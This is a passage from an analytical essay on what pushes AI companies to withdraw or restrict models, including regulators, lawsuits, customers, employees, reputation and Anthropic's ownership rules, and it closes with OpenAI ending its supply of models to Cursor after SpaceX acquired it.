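Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its market debut. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) raised a similar question about Anthropic's call in June for an industry slowdown, which came days after the company had reportedly filed to go public.

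A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Outsiders cannot check this. Another commenter replied that employees would probably expose a sham, which is reasonable but assumes that employees feel free to speak.

OpenAI had its own reasons to look careful in late September, when California's attorney general was already investigating the company, which was disclosing one incident after another. Both companies' concern could still be sincere, but restraint can benefit a company when the public can see it and it does not involve admitting that a product has already hurt people.

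### Forces that favour withdrawal

Regulators have the strongest record of getting models restricted. The US government's order took Fable 5 offline in June, and pressure from several governments preceded X's wider limits on Grok. On 10 June, two days before the order, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported Amodei's view that governments should have releases "blocked or reversed" if they fall short of high safety standards. After the order, Anthropic objected that the evidence was too thin. By November, Amodei was asking for a well-defined process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports giving the government this power but doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements, because the science of measuring AI risk is too immature.

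Lawsuits have had less visible effect on AI companies. California and dozens of families are suing OpenAI, but no public evidence shows that a lawsuit made an AI company withdraw a model. At the carmaker GM, by contrast, a victim's lawyer ended the delay by exposing the changed ignition switch. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with new safety laws (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Under such a rule, a company that keeps selling a model it knows is faulty risks looking careless. But the rule could also make companies reluctant to investigate, since it may be harder to prove carelessness about a fault that nobody found.

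Large customers can demand that a supplier fix a model that damages their business, and they have more influence than individual subscribers because a single contract may be worth billions of dollars. But they also depend on the model staying available, and the growth in OpenAI's sales after the Hugging Face break-in suggests that they seldom leave over harm to someone else.

Employees can put pressure on AI companies because skilled researchers are scarce. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international tools for slowing AI development. They wrote that each company faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) how he asked recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's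 safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice only to show that they would fit in at Anthropic.

Staff can also leave publicly. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety, spoke at the November protest, and several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company. Anthropic announced its pauses soon after the protest, but Amodei had been calling for slower development since September, so the protest was probably not the main cause.

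A reputation for safety gives a company something to lose if it keeps selling a dangerous model. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to act on its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes accepts short-term losses, but says that at other times it does not. After a launch, a reputation for safety can also discourage withdrawal, since a company known for safety has more to lose by admitting that it released a faulty model.

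Ownership rules affect who can punish managers for a costly withdrawal. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026) describes Anthropic's. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's shares, elects most of the board. On almost everything else, 50.1% of the vote belongs to one special share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would not reduce that vote. Their control ends if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days.

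Public shareholders therefore could not vote out Anthropic's leaders for taking a profitable model off the market. They could still sell their shares, which would make raising money more expensive for the company and reduce the value of employees' stock. The rules allow the company to hold a model back but don't require it to. The trust already existed in June, when Anthropic kept Fable 5 on sale until the government intervened, and the company can amend the trust's powers.

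### OpenAI ends its supply to Cursor

In August 2026, OpenAI showed that it was willing to cut off a large customer. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which also owns xAI, had acquired Cursor, a popular programming tool that lets developers choose between AI models. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end its contract with Cursor, with a proposed shutoff date of 12 November. It would not supply Cursor with any future models in the meantime.

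OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. The concern was reasonable because Cursor handles large amounts of OpenAI's output, which a rival could use to train its own models. But according to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), nobody had accused Cursor itself of misuse.

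IDC, a market research firm, judged that OpenAI's decision to stop supplying Cursor would also strengthen Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, and that OpenAI was willing to sacrifice revenue from Cursor for this. *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cursor was already offering Grok 4.5, a model built with the AI division of SpaceX, its new owner. Anthropic had similarly restricted access to Claude for Windsurf, another coding tool, when OpenAI was trying to buy it. Anthropic kept supplying Cursor, and IDC suggests that this may be because Anthropic values access to SpaceX's computers.

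Cutting off one customer is easier than withdrawing a model from everyone. OpenAI could give Cursor's users eleven weeks' notice, and IDC notes that they could still use supported OpenAI models by paying OpenAI directly. A company could rarely give that much notice if its model had a dangerous fault. Still, OpenAI accepted lost revenue, inconvenienced developers and an angry business partner, all of which companies also face when they withdraw a faulty model. Cursor's displaced customers might move to OpenAI's own Codex, though, whereas a safety withdrawal might send customers to a rival.
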